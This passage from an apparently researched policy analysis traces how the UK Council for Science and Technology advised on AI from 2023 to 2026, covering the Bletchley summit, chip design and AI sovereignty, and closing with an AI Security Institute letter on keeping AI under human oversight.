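McLean had much better opportunities to influence frontier AI policy than her fellow CST members. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 5 July (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that AI was one of her five priorities. She planned to make sure the taskforce had a wide enough range of experts, and to challenge its work. Soon after starting as Chief Scientific Adviser in April, she had attended Cabinet for an early discussion of AI. She was in touch with the government's Office for AI "close on daily", though she had not yet met Sunak alone.

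The Bletchley summit was consistent with two views McLean had given MPs. She thought that as many countries as possible should take part, because AI's risks would cross borders, and the government went on to invite China. She also liked the idea of an authoritative global assessment of those risks, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Clifford later said that the IPCC had inspired the scientific report agreed at the summit. McLean was probably one of several people who supported the idea. She told MPs that she had heard it in discussions within government, and Clifford noted that the president of the European Commission had called for something similar. McLean did not control the invitations or know what would be on the agenda, although she hoped it would include public acceptance of AI, because she did not want a repeat of the British row over genetically modified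 crops.

In October 2023 McLean's office, GO-Science, published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI. This gave her an obvious way to shape how the government understood those risks just before the summit. Any influence she had through the paper would be her own, not the CST's. The CST's summaries for September and December do not connect its members with the paper. McLean also seems to have kept her two jobs apart on AI. When she set out her priorities for MPs, she said she would work with the CST on climate change, but she did not mention the council when discussing AI.

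People who belonged to both councils could also have passed ideas between the two. The best candidate is Ottoline Leyser, who led the public research funder UK Research and Innovation. She attended the CST's June meeting and, a week later, the AI Council's final discussion of safety research. Adrian Smith, who also belonged to both, missed the AI Council's meetings in April and June. The AI Council's membership page also lists Mark Walport, a former co-chair of the CST who was a guest at its March meeting, and the education technology entrepreneur Priya Lakhani. Lakhani was attending CST meetings by March 2025, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *meeting summary, March 2025* (2025).

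The two councils shared so many members that they almost certainly knew about each other's work. If either advised the other on frontier AI, it is more likely that the AI Council advised the CST, because it had written two papers on the subject.

### The joint statement with American advisers

The CST gave national leaders its views on international AI policy in March 2024, four months after Bletchley. It met its American counterpart, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), in Washington on 14 March. The meeting arose from a 2021 promise by Boris Johnson and Joe Biden that the two councils would work together more closely. It produced the councils' *Joint Statement to Leaders* (2024), addressed to Sunak and Biden.

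The two councils supported international cooperation on AI and cited the Bletchley declaration as an example. They noted that private companies funded most AI development, and asked governments to consider carefully how much public money to spend on AI research and on what. They suggested that the British and American national academies might discuss this. They also wanted researchers in both countries to have safe access to accurate and representative data.

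The section on AI is worded less strongly than some other parts of the statement. The councils "recommend" that the two governments work with allies to understand geoengineering, including how to govern it, but on AI they mostly "encourage" and "support" work already under way. They do not propose a safety test, a rule for developers or a new institution, so it would be hard to attribute a later policy to them. Cooperation between the British and American AI safety institutes is the most obvious candidate, but Mian had told MPs in November 2023 that officials were already discussing it.

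According to the Council for Science and Technology's *joint meeting summary, March 2024* (2024), members discussed the results of the Bletchley summit, Biden's executive order on AI, data sharing and the energy use of AI computing. The summary records only one firm commitment, which did not concern AI. McLean agreed that GO-Science would write a practical guide to using social and behavioural science in emergencies.

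## Advice on AI chips and AI sovereignty, 2025 to 2026

The Council's advice on AI became much more specific after its 2024 statement with the Americans. In July 2025 it sent the government a report on designing AI chips in Britain, and a year later it wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the country's dependence on foreign AI. Both focused mainly on industry and national resilience rather than regulation or safety. The government later spent heavily on AI hardware, perhaps partly because of the chip report. But by the time the Council wrote to Narayan, ministers had already adopted much of the position it recommended.

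### The case for designing chips

The Council for Science and Technology's *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) begins by criticising people in Britain for confusing chip design with manufacturing. A leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture, but a factory costs around $20 billion. The Council wanted Britain to leave manufacturing to companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and concentrate on design, as Nvidia has done very profitably.

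Members chose AI chips because they expected sales to grow by about 30% a year until 2030, compared with 8% for the whole chip industry, and to make up more than half of the industry's revenue by then. These forecasts came largely from commercial market research firms and are rough, since together they imply that sales of all other chips would barely grow. The Council also argued on security grounds that, without British designs, the country's new AI data centres might depend on processors from one dominant supplier at a time of tariffs and export restrictions.

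The target was 50 new AI chip products in five years, from British companies or foreign ones with design centres in the UK. At about 100 designers per product, that would take 5,000 people, on top of the 7,000 the existing industry already needed. Britain produces about 9,000 electronic engineering graduates a year, and if a tenth of them became chip designers, the country would gain only 4,500 in five years. The target looks even more ambitious given that the Council named just one British AI chip start-up, Fractile, and thought there were very few others.

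The Council made six recommendations. It asked for more chip designers, through bursaries, fellowships and a shared university course. It also asked for more training in optoelectronics, which uses light to carry data between chips. It wanted DSIT and the Ministry of Defence to set clear objectives for the industry, and public investors to coordinate their support for chip companies from the first grant to production. The last two recommendations were for affordable facilities for small firms, and for help getting access to expensive design software and foreign factories.

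The Council also suggested that DSIT give lower priority to funding compound semiconductors, chips that use materials other than pure silicon, although Britain had a history of investing in them. It made an exception for optoelectronics. If ministers cut this funding to pay for AI chips, that would be better evidence of the Council's influence than another training scheme, because fewer people were probably asking for the cut.

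### What the government did about chips

The government was already doing some of what the Council recommended. It had preliminary plans for student bursaries, which the Council called "a very welcome step", and for a UK Semiconductor Centre that would help coordinate the sector. In the Spending Review, ministers had promised more investment in technology companies, and they had a Sovereign AI Unit to provide some of it. Completing these plans would not, by itself, be evidence that the Council had influenced ministers.

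The AI hardware plan is a better candidate. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £500 million going directly into British AI firms and £1.1 billion going through the hardware plan. The Council had complained that the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy of 2025, was "quiet on UK-designed chips", and less than a year later ministers had a large programme for AI hardware. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a plan of the same size in terms of sovereignty, and the Council had also presented its case in those terms.

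This is an uncredited and only moderately strong match. The minister did not mention the Council when giving the figures, and AI hardware is a much broader subject than British chip design. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, already had a programme on new kinds of AI hardware. The Council consulted the programme's director, Suraj Bramhavar, and Matt Clifford, who was then the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI Opportunities and had written the action plan. Clifford could have carried the Council's argument into Downing Street, but the Council could just as easily have picked it up from Clifford or Bramhavar.

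The Council also consulted the chief strategy officer of the state-owned British Business Bank, which it wanted to invest in chip companies. This made its advice more likely to reach people who could act on it. But five of the six recommendations named DSIT as a responsible department, and the government abolished DSIT a year later. That probably made those five harder to carry out, because no single team was left in charge of them.

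The Council kept working on one part of the report, and on 19 February 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister about photonics, the wider field of technologies that use light. The Council's *CST advice on growth and global leadership in photonics* (2026) mentions that its co-chairs met the Prime Minister's special advisers to discuss which technologies could help the economy grow. The Council clearly still had access to Downing Street, but the meeting is not evidence that anyone there took its advice on chips.

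The Council for Science and Technology's advice on health had a clearer result than its advice on chips. The summary of its December 2025 meeting records that members welcomed the government's implementation of some of their recommendations on preventing illness, particularly on obesity. The summary's list of updates does not mention chips, but the Council had published its chips report only four months earlier. The comparison is also limited because the Council, not a minister, connected the health measures with its advice.

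### The letter on AI sovereignty

The Council wrote to Narayan in July 2026, and the letter became public on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the Council defined AI sovereignty as having enough influence over AI's development and use for the country to meet its own goals and stay resilient under pressure. This does not require Britain to build everything itself. The Council wanted ministers to decide which technologies the country needed to develop and where it could safely rely on foreign suppliers.

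The Council warned that without urgent action, Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. It made four recommendations, according to *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026). It wanted the government to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also asked ministers to try out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

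The Council suggested setting aside time on national supercomputers for these trials. It also asked ministers to consider an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed.

Most of the letter's main points were familiar by July 2026. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, had published a brief, *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, in November 2025. The Technology Secretary had since defined AI sovereignty in a speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Leong, a government peer, had also explained the policy in a letter to another member of the Lords in early 2026.

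| Subject | The Council, July 2026 | Earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Enough influence over AI to meet national goals and stay resilient | ai@cam: keep the ability to make strategic choices about AI. UK government: reduce excessive dependence and become more resilient in national priorities |
| Reliance on other countries | Decide where it is acceptable | Leong: build resilience where it matters most, not total self-reliance |
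| Leading foreign models | Keep trusted access | Leong: Britain needs the most capable models to get the economic benefits |
| British technology | Develop selected capabilities and test British models in public services | UK government: back more British AI companies, especially in areas of strength |
| Coordination | Map the infrastructure and have one official coordinate investment decisions | ai@cam: connect research, industrial strategy and government purchasing |

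MPs were also pressing ministers on the subject. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, held a debate on technology sovereignty on 10 March and followed it with a letter. Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April, calling the subject "complex and multifaceted" and offering to discuss it further. That summer Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies and had to fix start-up funding and build more of the technology itself. American restrictions on Anthropic, a leading AI company, probably strengthened that argument more than a parliamentary debate could.

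The CST therefore joined an existing consensus. The AI Council had made a similar case about language models in December 2022, and the £1.6 billion was government policy before the CST wrote to Narayan. Narayan also needed little persuading, as Computer Weekly noted that he had given an interview earlier in July about why AI and digital sovereignty mattered to Britain's economy and security.

The letter could still influence how the government spends its money, but less than seven weeks after publication it is too early to judge. If ministers adopt its proposals for one coordinating official and for supercomputer time, and nobody else had suggested them first, that would be reasonable evidence of influence because the proposals are specific. Adopting the open-source model would be weaker evidence, because the idea came from the Turing Institute.

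The three-month delay in publishing the letter also meant that others made similar demands in public first. In September, technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Nine days after the Council's letter came out, the trade body UKAI called the government's approach too fragmented and asked for a unified plan in the Budget. Its warning, used in the headline of Woollacott (2026), *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, was a more dramatic version of the Council's. AI companies would gain from this kind of spending, so ministers who want to defend it may find an independent council's support useful, even if the letter was not the reason for the policy.

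### Who advises the Prime Minister on AI

Andy Burnham's new government reorganised AI policy in the same month that the Council wrote to Narayan. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce on 24 July, with Patrick Vallance as chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister. Narayan would lead the taskforce and attend Cabinet. The AI Security Institute, which grew out of the 2023 taskforce, would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

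The taskforce partly matches the Council's request for clearer coordination, since its job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. But the Council's letter is unlikely to have prompted it, because governments rarely reorganise departments within weeks of receiving advice. Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, criticised the government for spreading responsibility for AI across four departments. By September, MPs were writing to Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and a new business department (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

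Vallance probably now has more influence on AI policy than anyone else who has co-chaired the Council, but his route to the job makes it hard to credit the Council. He had led a review of technology regulation in 2023 and then become science minister. The Cabinet Office attributed his appointment to his scientific and public sector experience and highlighted his leadership of the Vaccine Taskforce during the pandemic, but did not mention his years on the Council. He knows how the Council works and could easily give its advice a hearing, but he could also make it less necessary by advising the Prime Minister on science himself.

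The AI Security Institute has a much more visible role in frontier AI than the Council. When the institute published its first report on the abilities of advanced models, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI Adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute can also test some models before their public release, and the Council's part-time members cannot offer anything similar. The minister who gave the Lords the figures for sovereign AI said that the institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

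On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. In those parts, the directors said they were highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham then set out four principles for international agreement, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers. He also sent the committee a letter on AI (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

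This is an unusually clear case of credited influence. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister said that his intervention had come from the institute and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The letter probably did not change his mind suddenly. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and conversations to prepare for it were already under way. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, pointed out that the principles echoed his own committee's report from two weeks earlier.

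The Prime Minister's Office gave a similar account in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which names the institute and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not the Council. It also announces a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and points to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. Burnham told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. Some of it could have come privately from the Council or the Chief Scientific Adviser, but Downing Street's account credits neither.
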